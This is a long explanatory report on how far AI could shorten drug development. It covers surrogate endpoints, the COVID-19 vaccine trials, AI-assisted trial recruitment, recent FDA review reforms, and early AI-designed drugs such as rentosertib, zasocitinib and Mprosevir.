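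Researchers first have to show that changes in the surrogate predict changes in the outcome. In 2020, Dennis Black and colleagues pooled the records of 91,779 people from 23 placebo-controlled trials and found that the more a drug raised hip bone density over two years, the more it reduced fractures. Replacing three to five years of follow-up with two would make that stage 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast.

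According to Teslo, it took 12 years to qualify bone density as an endpoint, meaning to get regulators to accept it for drug trials in general. She blames obstacles other than the science: the data were scattered among many companies, few organizations wanted to pay for a result that any competitor could use, and the regulatory process was long and unclear. AI could have done the analysis much faster, but it couldn't have made companies share their data. The effort also depended on decades of completed fracture trials. In a disease without such trials, researchers have to run at least one that measures both the surrogate and the final outcome, so the first drug gets no benefit from the surrogate.

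A surrogate can also mislead. In a 1990 trial of 202 women with osteoporosis, fluoride raised bone density in the spine by 35% over four years. It didn't significantly reduce spinal fractures, and women taking it had about three times as many fractures elsewhere as those on placebo. The new bone was dense but weak. Bone density predicts fractures well for drugs that resemble those in the pooled trials, but less well for drugs that work in a completely new way. If researchers use AI to invent many such drugs, they will have to test some of them in trials that count actual fractures.

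### How the COVID-19 vaccines took nine months

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best evidence that trials can be much faster. The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine on March 16, 2020, and the FDA authorized it for emergency use on December 18, nine months later. The agency did not fully approve a COVID-19 vaccine until August 2021, when it approved the one from Pfizer and BioNTech.

Scientists had done much of the work on COVID-19 vaccines before the pandemic. By 2017, they had learned to hold the spike protein of a related coronavirus, MERS, in the shape that the immune system needs to recognize. They had spent decades learning to make RNA that the body tolerates, and developed tiny fat droplets to carry it into cells. Moderna had already tested RNA vaccines against other viruses in people. Because of this earlier work, Moderna could settle on a design within days of seeing the new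 virus's genome.

The companies also overlapped steps that normally follow one another. Pfizer and BioNTech combined several phases in one trial, while Moderna started phase III before phase II had finished. Governments helped pay for production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and regulators reviewed data as they arrived. The gaps between trials add up to about 17 months in an ordinary drug program, according to Drug Store News' *IQVIA 2025 report sizes trends new drug launches other areas*, but the vaccine programs had almost none. Moderna recruited 30,000 people in about three months.

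Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine had a very strong effect, as Amodei says. Of the 170 people in the trial's main analysis who fell ill, 162 had received the placebo and eight the vaccine. Even far fewer cases would have been convincing evidence that the vaccine worked. If the first ten had all been in the placebo group, an ineffective vaccine would have produced that result only about once in 1,000 trials.

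But those cases appeared quickly only because the virus was spreading fast. People in the placebo group fell ill at a rate of about 7% a year, and the main analysis covered an average of six weeks per person. At a tenth of that rate, the same volunteers would have needed about 15 months to produce as many cases. A US government trial of a Zika vaccine ran into this problem in 2017. More than 2,000 people took part, but the epidemic faded and too few of them caught the virus to show whether the vaccine worked.

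Even with such a strong effect, the FDA wanted half of the participants to have at least two months of safety follow-up after their last dose. Pfizer reached that point in mid-November, just as it finished counting cases. Proving sooner that the vaccine worked would therefore have saved little time under the FDA's rules.

Amodei suggests that the COVID-19 vaccines could have taken two months. Two months after its first injection, Moderna had reported virus-blocking antibodies in eight volunteers. Authorizing the vaccine then would have meant using antibodies as a surrogate endpoint before anyone had shown that they protected people from the disease. In hindsight, early authorization would have saved many lives, but nobody could have been sure of that in May 2020. The same policy would also have allowed a vaccine that produced antibodies but gave little protection.

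Even the full trials were too small to find every important side effect. In 2021, after millions of people had received the RNA vaccines, doctors noticed that the vaccines sometimes caused heart inflammation. The risk was highest in young men, at roughly one in 10,000 after the second dose.

A company with enough money could copy much of this for an ordinary drug by overlapping trials, building the factory early and opening many hospital sites at once. But it couldn't make the trial's endpoint appear within weeks, as it did among the tens of thousands of volunteers in the vaccine trials. The vaccines are therefore a good model for treatments of acute infections, but not for drugs against diseases that progress slowly.

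### Measured effects of AI on trials

The best evidence that AI can speed up a trial comes from a randomized test in a heart failure study, described in Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds*. Researchers at this Boston-area hospital group randomly split 4,476 patients into two groups. Staff read the medical records of one group themselves, while an AI tool screened the other group's records and staff quickly checked the patients it selected. In the same amount of time, AI-assisted screening found 458 eligible patients and manual screening found 284. The researchers then called all the eligible patients without knowing which method had found them, and 35 from the AI group joined the study, compared with 19 from the other.

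Recruitment was therefore about 1.8 times as fast, but so few people joined that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from just above 1 to about 3. Recruiting 1.8 times as fast would shorten the 38-month trial described earlier by about seven months, making it 1.2 times as fast overall. Only about 8% of the eligible patients the AI tool found agreed to take part, so persuading people may now be a bigger obstacle than finding them.

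Most other studies measure how well AI reads records, not how soon a trial finishes. Saram Consulting's *Four Points of Accuracy, Fifty Points of Marketing* (2026) reviews several of them. In a randomized comparison using the records of 355 cancer patients, staff were right 76.1% of the time with AI help and 71.5% without it. TrialGPT, a system that matches patients to trials, cut screening time by 42.6% in a test with only two doctors. In three cancer trials, Paradigm Health's software reduced the number of patients staff had to check. In a fourth, it doubled the number of eligible patients.

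Saram Consulting could find no original source for the popular claim that machine learning speeds up trials by 30 to 50%. It also lists no improvement in a trial that was under way, but it overlooks the Mass General Brigham result.

AI could also widen the pool of patients. Trials often exclude people for reasons that have little to do with safety, and *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes Trial Pathfinder, a program that uses real patients' records to test what would happen if researchers relaxed the eligibility rules. Another approach is to reduce the number of patients a trial needs. Mahajan cites Unlearn.AI, which uses data from old trials to simulate a control group so that the sponsor can recruit fewer people for a real one. He expects methods like this to work eventually, but says it isn't obvious that any of them has worked yet.

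A trial that needs fewer patients may not finish much sooner. In adaptive trials, researchers change the trial as results come in, following rules set in advance. For example, they might drop a dose that isn't working. Tufts CSDD (2021) found that these trials typically enroll 45% fewer patients than traditional ones but finish only 86 days sooner.

The IQVIA Institute found that trials took longer in 2025, so industry-wide figures don't yet show a faster process. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, sees AI's effect so far in smaller companies' success rates, not in overall speed.

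If AI greatly increases the number of drug candidates, recruitment could slow down because more trials would compete for the same patients. *Translating evidence into practice* reports that about 7% of adults with cancer join a treatment study. With ten times as many cancer trials of the same size, about 70% would have to join. More effective drugs would ease the shortage. If a typical new drug halved the risk instead of cutting it by 20%, each trial would need about an eighth as many patients, so ten times as many trials would need only slightly more patients in total than today.

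## Regulatory review and permission to test

Regulators affect development time by deciding when a company may start testing a product in people, how much evidence it has to collect, and whether that evidence justifies approval. These decisions add very different amounts of time. The FDA typically spends less than a year reviewing a drug application, while the human trials behind it take more than six years.

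### Permission, evidence and reading

In the United States, a company that wants to give people a new drug for the first time sends the FDA an investigational new drug application, or IND. The trial can start 30 days later unless the FDA objects. Makers of high-risk implants file a different application, which also has a 30-day limit. An ethics committee must approve the trial as well.

| | Drug | Complex implant |
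|---|---|---|
| FDA's decision on starting human tests | 30 days | 30 days |
| Collecting the evidence in people | 6.5 years | 6.6 years |
| Reviewing the application | 9.9 months | 17.4 months |

If the FDA could review a drug application instantly, the 13.5-year project in the time budget would take 12.7 years, a speed-up factor of 1.07. An instant review would save the average implant maker 17.4 months, shortening its project from 13.1 years to 11.6, a factor of 1.12. Part of that review time is spent waiting for the company to answer questions, which doesn't count toward the 180 days the law gives the FDA to decide on a high-risk device. AI that helped companies send complete applications might therefore save as much time as AI that helped the FDA read them.

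Requiring less evidence would save more time. If the FDA approved drugs after phase II, patients would get them about 2.5 years sooner, three times the saving from instant review. However, based on the phase III success rate that Teslo cites, about 42% of those drugs would be ones that now fail in phase III. Even dropping the requirement for trials entirely wouldn't save all the years they take, because a careful company would still run many of them to find the right dose and to convince doctors and insurers.

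### Starting a trial in the United States, Australia and China

The FDA's 30-day review of an investigational new drug application (IND) is a small part of the wait before a first trial. *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a reform plan from the FDA's parent department, HHS, reports an average of 380 days between a company's request for a preliminary meeting with the agency and its IND. The company may wait up to 60 days for the meeting. It spends much of the remaining time on animal tests and manufacturing data, some of which the FDA considers unnecessary at that stage. After the IND takes effect, ethics approval and contracts with hospitals can add up to 13 months.

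Australia doesn't require the regulator's permission for most early trials. As Teslo explains, an ethics committee with scientific expertise reviews the trial, and the sponsor then notifies the regulator, which can inspect the trial or stop it. HHS reports that Australian trials can begin fewer than 70 days after the sponsor submits its final protocol. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that hospitals there can start giving patients a drug in about half the time American hospitals take.

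China still requires permission, and its official waiting period is about as long as the American one. But applicants there must commit to starting the trial within 12 weeks of applying, according to HHS. For some cell and gene therapies, Chinese doctors can also begin their own trials under looser oversight. Clinical Trials Arena's *US launches Operation Trailblazer to strengthen clinical trials* gives an average of seven months for a phase I trial in China, compared with 17 or more in the United States, and puts the cost 32% to 52% lower in China. Since the waiting periods are similar, most of the difference in time must come from contracts, ethics review and recruitment. Matching China's speed would save an American drug project about ten months, roughly as much as instant review would.

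Some of that gain may disappear later. *Advancing Innovation in Early-Stage Clinical Trials* (Hwang, 2026), a Harvard physician's written testimony to Congress, reports that the FDA took 12 months to review cancer drugs from China and seven months to review others. About one in eight Chinese cancer trials gave the comparison group a worse treatment than local guidelines recommended. Yet the Chinese drugs that won approval were more than twice as likely as others to offer patients a substantial benefit. The findings on review times and benefits are preliminary and cover only drugs good enough to be sold abroad.

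In June 2026, the FDA responded with its own plans to help trials start sooner. It published clearer lists of the manufacturing data a first trial needs, and it estimates that companies could save 6 to 12 months by collecting only those data (FDA, 2026). It is also considering a rule that would let one ethics committee approve a trial for all participating hospitals, instead of having dozens of committees review the same document.

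The FDA also wants fewer animal tests. Companies have usually tested conventional drugs in two animal species before giving them to people. HHS says one species may now be enough in some cases, and tests on human cells or computer models could sometimes replace animals altogether. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the FDA issued three draft guidance documents on the subject. The time saved depends on which tests companies drop. The longest ones usually overlap with human trials, so dropping them would spare many animals but wouldn't bring most drugs to market much sooner.

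### Reviewing a drug in two months

In June 2025, Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, announced a voucher program to shorten reviews. It aimed to complete them in one to two months instead of six or more, without changing the standards for approval, according to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*. Companies could submit an application in parts, and senior officials met with the review team to discuss its conclusions.

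The target left out some of the work. The FDA planned about 60 days for preliminary checks, 14 to 21 days to accept the formal application, and 30 to 60 days to review it, for a total of about three and a half to four and a half months.

CSPI, a consumer group that opposes the program, found that the first seven approvals came an average of 102 days after the FDA announced each voucher, with a range of three to 189 days (CSPI 2026). These intervals don't measure review time, because the voucher and the application can arrive months apart. The research firm AgencyIQ challenged Makary's claim that the FDA had approved a combination of two cancer drugs in a record 55 days, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

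The FDA's National Priority Voucher program seems to have saved time. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers had won approval by November 2026, several of them at least eight months sooner than they otherwise would have. Eight months is most of the time faster review could save on a typical drug, but only 5% of a 13.5-year project.

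The voucher program also required a lot of reviewers' attention. CSPI cites a news report that the FDA's dermatology division had to work exclusively on one voucher drug, bitopertin, and still asked for more time. The FDA has awarded no new vouchers since Makary left in May 2026. McGovern cites a Reuters report that the agency has shelved the program, but HHS denies this.

AI might allow fast reviews without taking staff away from other drugs. OpenAI notes that the FDA began using AI in its reviews in May 2025, but gives no figure for the time saved. In December 2025, the agency qualified an AI tool for drug development for the first time. The tool helps assess liver disease in trials. Even if AI could read applications much faster, the FDA would still need to inspect factories and wait for companies to answer its questions.

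### One pivotal trial instead of two

For decades the FDA usually required two successful pivotal trials, so that one lucky result wouldn't be enough for approval. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026), Makary and Prasad, who led the FDA center that regulates vaccines and gene therapies at the time, announced that the agency would normally ask for one trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory studies of how the drug works or results from similar drugs. Draft guidance followed in June. According to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a company will generally need either a "highly persuasive" trial or strong confirmatory evidence, and may still need a larger or longer trial to show that the drug is safe.

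The FDA's one-trial policy is a smaller change than it sounds, because most new drugs already reached the market on the basis of a single trial. According to BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*, 66% of the new drugs that the FDA's main drug center approved in 2024 relied on one trial. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that approvals since 2017 have most often had one supporting study.

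Dropping one of two trials also doesn't save the whole length of that trial, since companies often run both at the same time. The 38-month trial described earlier spends 16 months on recruitment. If two such trials were competing for the same patients, canceling one might save about eight months. If they recruited in different countries, canceling one might save no time. It would still save the cost of a pivotal trial, which Prasad and Makary put at $30 million to $150 million, and the company could spend that money on testing another drug. The policy may therefore speed up overall progress more than it shortens the development of any one drug.

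Requiring one trial instead of two risks letting more ineffective drugs reach patients. Prasad and Makary calculate that a drug with no effect has a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial by luck, but only a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two. The number of such drugs approved also depends on how many enter pivotal trials. The table assumes that a trial detects 90% of the drugs that work, and it leaves out confirmatory evidence.

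| Drugs entering pivotal trials that really work | Useless drugs among those that pass one trial | Useless drugs among those that pass two |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7% | Less than 0.1% |
| 5% | 35% | 1.4% |

A second trial will add little if AI gets better at predicting which drugs work, but it will become much more valuable if companies instead use AI to fill their trials with weak candidates. It would reduce errors in both cases, though nobody can say by how much in general. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former FDA officials wanted far more detail than a short journal article could provide. One of them, Peter Pitts, noted that relying on one trial could also mean a faster rejection.

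### A treatment for one patient

Some treatments can reach a patient within months because no ordinary trial is possible. In early 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby who had a rare genetic disease that lets toxic ammonia build up in the blood. They used a CRISPR therapy that scientists had designed for him alone, which took six months to develop, according to OpenAI. Researchers couldn't have recruited hundreds of patients with the same mutations, because he may have been the only one.

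The FDA has since proposed a route to market for treatments like this, based on what it calls a plausible mechanism. Developers have to know the cause of the disease, show that the treatment corrects it, and show that patients do better than the usual course of the disease would predict. Results from a few patients with different mutations could then support approval. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) warns that safety data may be limited when these drugs are approved.

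Later treatments could be even quicker. McGuireWoods' *Key FDA Updates* describes draft guidance that would let developers of gene-editing therapies reuse manufacturing data, animal studies and trial designs from earlier products. AI could help design each new edit, while most of the safety evidence would carry over from the previous one. This approach works best for diseases with a single known cause that scientists can correct directly, and would be much less useful for depression or heart disease, where many genes and habits each contribute a little.

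### Would the rules bend for better treatments?

Regulators wrote today's rules for drugs that mostly fail or help only a little. Amodei and others expect human constraints such as these rules to loosen once AI produces much better treatments, and there are precedents. The FDA approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in March 1987, about 20 months after the first patient took it. AIDS activists demanded faster access to other drugs, and in 1992 the agency created a program that lets patients have some drugs before the final evidence is available. In 1996 it approved another HIV drug, indinavir, in 42 days.

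The leukemia drug imatinib is an even better example of how a strong effect can speed up approval. Its human testing and review took less than three years, compared with eight in the drug estimate. Prasad and Makary note that the FDA approved the drug in 2001 because it restored patients' blood counts, and that deaths from the disease then fell sharply enough to show in national statistics.

Competition between countries also puts pressure on regulators. Hwang reports that the United States and the European Union accounted for nearly 90% of early cancer trials in 2015 but only about half by 2023, mostly because China was running many more. Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) describes a growing consensus among policymakers that American rules for early trials are too rigid. If one country approved an AI-designed cure for a common cancer, other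 countries would find it hard to make patients wait another five years.

Governments can also act quickly, as they did when they used emergency powers to authorize the COVID-19 vaccines. On April 18, 2026, President Trump ordered the FDA to speed up work on psychedelic drugs, and six days later the agency awarded vouchers to three companies developing treatments for depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. But political pressure doesn't always benefit the best treatments, and it can't produce missing data. None of the three drugs had won approval by mid-November.

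Lasting changes are usually much slower. Congress gave the FDA clear authority to accept a single trial in 1997, but the agency didn't make this its stated default until 2026. Quick changes can also be easy to reverse, and a company planning seven years of trials gains little from a rule that may last only one year. In *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, DeGette (2026), the senior Democrat on the House health subcommittee, criticized the FDA for announcing policies in journal articles and podcasts, and for demanding a new trial of a gene therapy for Huntington's disease after indicating that it wouldn't require one. DeGette had asked the agency about several of the articles, and in July 2026 it replied that they weren't official policy. One of them announced the plausible-mechanism route, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*,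 so developers have to rely on the separate guidance.

A sharp rise in drug applications could also overwhelm reviewers. DeGette says the government eliminated 3,500 FDA jobs in early 2025, and *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026. If AI raised the number of applications to 100 a year and reviewers could finish only 50, 150 would be waiting after three years, and a new one would wait three more years before anyone read it. Review would then be a serious bottleneck, as it was before 1992, when the median review took more than two years. The FDA could prevent this by using AI to help reviewers and hiring more of them with the fees companies pay, but it would have to start before the applications arrived.

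### Harms that regulators caught and missed

Rules can also get stricter after a disaster. In September 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more. Before the company could satisfy her, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few in the United States. Congress responded in 1962 with a law requiring companies to prove their drugs work. Kelsey raised her first objections within two months, so Americans were protected by her refusal to approve the drug without better evidence, rather than by slow reading. An AI reviewer would need the same authority to refuse approval.

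Regulators have also missed dangers. Hwang describes a 2006 trial in London in which six healthy volunteers suffered a catastrophic immune reaction within 90 minutes of their first dose of an antibody. Monkeys had tolerated much larger doses. The doctors had injected the volunteers only minutes apart, so all six had received the drug before anyone became seriously ill. Some of the most valuable safeguards take very little time. If the doctors had treated one person and waited a day, they could have spared the other five.

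More animal testing probably wouldn't have prevented that disaster, which supports the FDA's search for alternatives. In June 2026, the FDA proposed using computer models to choose the first human dose of some drugs with complex mechanisms. But those models also need checking. Hwang cites two trials after that disaster in which extensive laboratory and animal testing failed to reveal fatal risks. One volunteer became brain-dead in 2016, and four children died in a gene therapy trial that Hwang dates to 2020.

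Hwang supports faster trials if they come with protections. The FDA has proposed a pilot program in which universities and contract research companies would help sponsors prepare their investigational new drug applications and would also review those applications. Hwang wants a strict separation between the staff who write a trial plan and those who judge it, and wants the FDA to keep direct control of high-risk trials.

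There is also some evidence that faster approval leads to more safety problems. CSPI cites a study of drugs approved between 1997 and 2014, which found that drugs from the FDA's expedited programs had a 38% higher rate of safety-related label changes after approval than other drugs. Reviewers having less time could explain the difference, but so could weaker evidence, since expedited drugs often treat serious diseases and reach the market after smaller trials.

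### Waiting for insurers to pay

Approval lets a company sell its product, but many patients can't get it until an insurer agrees to pay. In 2023, Stanford researchers reported in *JAMA Health Forum* on 64 new medical technologies that the FDA had authorized. Only 28 had obtained even limited coverage from Medicare, the US government's insurance program for older people, and the median wait was 5.7 years. That is about four times as long as the FDA's review of an implant.

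The wait for insurance coverage comes after development ends, so a faster route to approval wouldn't shorten it. In 2024, Medicare created a program meant to settle coverage of some new devices within six months of approval, but it expects to accept only about five a year. Insurers often want evidence that the FDA doesn't require, such as data on whether a device helps older patients or works better than a cheaper treatment. A manufacturer can save years by collecting that evidence during the pivotal trial instead of starting another study after approval.

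## What AI-designed drugs and surveys of scientists show so far

Companies have been testing AI-designed drugs in people since 2020, long enough to compare the development times of a few with the usual timeline. AI seems to have shortened the search for a molecule, in some cases from several years to 18 months or less, but there is little sign that it has shortened human trials. By early December 2026, China had approved one drug that scientists found with AI's help, a pill for COVID-19, and the FDA had approved none.

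### What counts as AI-designed

A drug is AI-designed in the strict sense if an AI system generated its molecule. Companies and journalists also use the label when AI only found the target, picked the best of many existing molecules or predicted how a molecule would behave in the body. There is no agreed minimum for AI's contribution, and machine learning is now so common in drug research that a broad enough definition would cover most new drugs.

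The psoriasis pill zasocitinib shows how loosely people use the term "AI-designed". BioSpace describes it as designed with AI, and Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry* credits an AI-driven design for how well it fits its target. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, the drug's inventor, Nimbus Therapeutics, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Peter Tummino, Nimbus's head of research, wouldn't describe it as the first AI drug to reach approval, because the company found the compound in 2020.

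A loose label makes it easy to credit AI with a success afterwards. When a cancer vaccine from Moderna made headlines in 2026, people in Silicon Valley cited it as proof that AI was now discovering cancer vaccines. Transformer calls that a huge stretch because the vaccine's developers used ordinary machine learning and began human trials before ChatGPT existed.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the best test of AI in drug discovery so far, because AI chose the target as well as the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills patients within two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine (2026), the drug's developer, describes how one AI program combined data from scarred tissue with papers and patents, and ranked a little-studied protein called TNIK first among targets of its type. Another program generated molecules to block TNIK,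 and chemists made and tested the most promising.

The search began in 2019 and produced a candidate 18 months later, in February 2021. The estimated speedup depends on how long such a search usually takes. Insilico puts the usual time at 2.5 to 4 years, which makes its search about 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast. Hebenstreit and colleagues put it at at least five to six years, which makes the search more than three times as fast. They also cite industry reports that AI cuts the time and cost of preclinical research by 25 to 50%, which would make that research only 1.3 to 2 times as fast.

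The trials have not been unusually fast. The first volunteers took the drug in November 2021, and the first phase IIa results came in November 2024. Insilico decided to skip phase IIb in China, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*, but the first phase III patient didn't receive a dose until September 2026. The trial registry lists the main results as expected in October 2029. If approval follows in 2030, human testing and review will have taken more than eight years, close to the 8.3-year median for innovative drugs. The whole project would then have taken about 11 years, compared with 13.5 in the standard estimate, a speed-up factor of 1.2.

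In Phase III, 320 patients will receive either the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. The main results are expected three years after the first dose, so at least two of those years will be spent recruiting patients and analyzing data.

Nobody knows yet whether rentosertib works. In the phase IIa trial, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 milliliters more air after 12 weeks than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 milliliters less. But Insilico divided 71 patients among four groups, so each average came from about 18 people, and the trial's main purpose was to check safety. The result justified a larger trial, a stage that most new drug targets don't reach.

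### Zasocitinib and Mprosevir

Zasocitinib blocks TYK2, an inflammation-related protein that other companies were already targeting. Nimbus was working on TYK2 drugs by October 2017, when it signed a partnership covering them, so it needed at least two years to find the compound. The Japanese company Takeda agreed to pay $4 billion upfront for the drug in December 2022, soon after Nimbus presented phase IIb results, as Fierce Biotech's *Takeda bets $4B upfront on Nimbus' phase 3-ready prospect* reports. Successful phase III results came three years later, in December 2025. The FDA expects to decide on the drug in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

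That would be about seven years from identifying the compound to approval, compared with nine in the standard estimate. The disease probably explains much of the difference, because doctors can see within 16 weeks whether a patient's skin has cleared.

Zasocitinib is also a good test of Amodei's argument that better drugs need smaller trials. In two phase III trials, about 70% of patients on the drug had clear or almost clear skin at week 16, compared with about 12% on a placebo. By the standard formula for comparing two percentages, a trial of 26 people would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Takeda's phase III results cover nearly 3,000 people because the company also had to look for side effects and compare the drug with its rivals.

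Computer-aided design may have improved zasocitinib's quality more than it sped up the drug's development. In a direct comparison with Sotyktu, an approved pill that blocks the same protein, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients, and Sotyktu did so for 14%.

The drug that China approved, Mprosevir, came from Westlake University in Hangzhou. Scientists there started with 49 billion compounds, each identified by a DNA tag, and found more than 100 that seemed to stick to a protein the coronavirus needs to copy itself. *China aprueba la comercialización del primer fármaco innovador asistido por IA* (People's Daily, 2026) reports that an AI model narrowed these to nine within days and that six of the nine proved highly active. Tide News, a Chinese outlet, reports that the team chose its molecule six months after it first copied the gene for the viral protein. The team spent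 two more years trying to improve the molecule but found nothing better.

The university says the work took three and a half years from the initial discovery to the end of the trials. If that period started when the team formed in March 2020, the trials ended around September 2023, and conditional approval took about three more years. Pfizer, which had an old compound against SARS to start from, won US emergency authorization in December 2021 for Paxlovid, which targets the same protein. Short trials are normal for a disease that most people recover from within weeks, so Mprosevir's quick development is weak evidence that AI shortens timelines. Huang Jing, one of its developers, told Science and Technology Daily that AI has made drug research cheaper and more efficient but hasn't yet transformed the whole process.

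| | Standard estimate | Rentosertib | Zasocitinib | Mprosevir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What AI did | – | Ranked targets and generated the molecule | Helped assess 13,000 compounds | Narrowed 100 compounds to nine |
| Start of search to candidate | 4.5 years | 1.5 years | At least 2 years | About 6 months |
| Candidate to market | 9 years | About 9 years, if approved in 2030 | About 7 years, if approved in March 2027 | About 6 years |
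| Status in December 2026 | – | Phase III | FDA review | Conditional approval in China |

### Isomorphic Labs

Isomorphic Labs, the best-funded company in the field, has no trial results. Google's parent company, Alphabet, founded it in 2021 to build on AlphaFold, and Demis Hassabis runs it alongside Google DeepMind. In January 2025, Hassabis hoped to have its drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. In November 2026, the company raised $5 billion, six months after raising $2.1 billion (Taylor, 2026). It reported good preclinical results in cancer and immune diseases at the time, but described its first programs as still moving "towards clinical trials" (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

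Isomorphic's design software may well be much better than the tools that produced rentosertib, which date from 2019 to 2021. Trials will take years to show whether that matters. If Isomorphic's first drug enters trials in 2027 and takes the median 8.3 years, approval will come in 2035.

### Do AI-designed drugs succeed more often?

Finding a drug quickly is of little use if the drug then fails. The British company Exscientia took less than a year to find DSP-1181, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder. In January 2020 it became one of the first AI-designed drugs to enter trials, but Exscientia's partner dropped it after phase I.

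*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) is the best-known attempt to count successes and failures, and it covers trials that ended by late 2023. The table adds the range of true success rates consistent with these small counts.

| | Completed | Succeeded | 95% confidence range | Usual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 24 | 21 (88%) | 68% to 97% | Roughly 40% to 70%, depending on the source |
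| Phase II | 10 | 4 (40%) | 12% to 74% | 28% |

The phase I result is promising, and a higher pass rate is plausible because AI can already predict some of the properties that make a molecule unsafe or cause the body to break it down too quickly. If AI raised that rate from 50% to 88% and changed nothing else, a drug's overall chance of approval would rise from 6.7% to about 12%, but trials would take just as long.

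But some of the difference may not be due to AI. The count includes drugs against well-understood targets and old drugs that AI matched to new diseases, both of which are more likely to succeed than a new molecule against a new target. Companies also decide for themselves which drugs to call AI-discovered, and they sometimes drop drugs for financial reasons.

Four successes in ten phase II trials are almost no evidence about whether AI raises the success rate, because that result could easily happen at the ordinary rate of 28%. If AI doubled that rate, about 22 completed trials would probably be enough to show it. Detecting a rise from 28% to 40% would take about 115 trials.

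Mahajan would count it as success if the failure rate for cancer drugs fell from 95% to 70%. Developers would then need to test three or four candidates for each approval, compared with 20 now.

AI can also raise the number of approvals by supplying more candidates. Insilico says it takes an average of 12 to 18 months to find a candidate, and that it makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules for each. By July 2026 it had produced 31 candidates and had permission to test 13 of them in people. At the usual 6.7% success rate, those 13 would yield about one approved drug.

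### Seven hours saved and a longer list of ideas

Scientists outside the drug industry also report that AI saves them time. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they thought it saved them nearly seven hours a week. At that rate, 45 hours of work would take about 38, a speed-up factor of about 1.2.

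Yet 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing and checking.

For example, a laboratory that thinks of ten ideas a month, can test eight and already has 40 waiting would have a backlog of 64 after a year. If AI raised the number of ideas to 15 a month but the number of tests only to nine, the backlog after that year would be 112, even though the laboratory would have tested 12 more ideas than it would without AI. If it tested ideas in order, a new one would then wait more than a year.

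A longer backlog can be useful because scientists can test ideas in any order. If AI can identify which of the 112 ideas are most likely to be right, the laboratory will make more discoveries from the same number of tests. Otherwise, most of the extra ideas are of very little use.

A testing bottleneck isn't the only possible explanation for the survey result:

- **Cheap ideas.** AI can list 50 hypotheses in a minute, and scientists may count ones they would never have bothered to write down before.
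- **Less money.** Many American scientists lost grants in 2025, and a laboratory with fewer staff tests less.
- **Ordinary growth.** Backlogs may have been growing before anyone used AI, since a good experiment usually raises more questions than it answers.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to count the experiments that laboratories finish and compare scientists who use AI heavily with similar scientists who rarely use it. If testing is the bottleneck, backlogs should grow most where experiments are slow, as in animal research, and least where a computer can test an idea overnight.

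The time savings are also only the scientists' own estimates. In a 2025 experiment by the research group METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging how much time they save.

### Forecasts that can be checked

In surveys that Anthropic published in October 2026, 91% of the company's employees who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. These are predictions about what AI will be able to do, and they are easy to mistake for predictions about medicine. The employees know the technology better than most people, but many also own shares in the company.

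Outside experts have been more cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that it happens this century. The median expert answered 2050. Outperforming professionals in all those occupations is much harder than making one great discovery. The panel also answered in April and May 2026, before some of AI's biggest results in mathematics.

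Even if Anthropic's employees are right, patients may wait a long time to benefit. Scientists showed in 2012 that they could program CRISPR to cut DNA, and regulators approved the first CRISPR-based treatment in late 2023. At that pace, a comparable discovery in 2030 would lead to a treatment in 2041.

Forecasts about medicine itself range from a single FDA decision to the end of most disease.

| Date | Forecast | Who made it |
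|---|---|---|
| Mid-March 2027 | The FDA decides on zasocitinib | The FDA's review timetable |
| Late 2028 to early 2029 | Main phase III results for GB-0895, an asthma antibody that Generate Biomedicines improved with AI | Trial registry |
| September 2029 to September 2030 | Rentosertib wins approval, if all goes well | A lead investigator of its trial |
| About 2035 | The end of disease may be within reach | Hassabis, April 2025 |
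| September 2031 to September 2036 | AI could help cure most diseases | Amodei, September 2026 |

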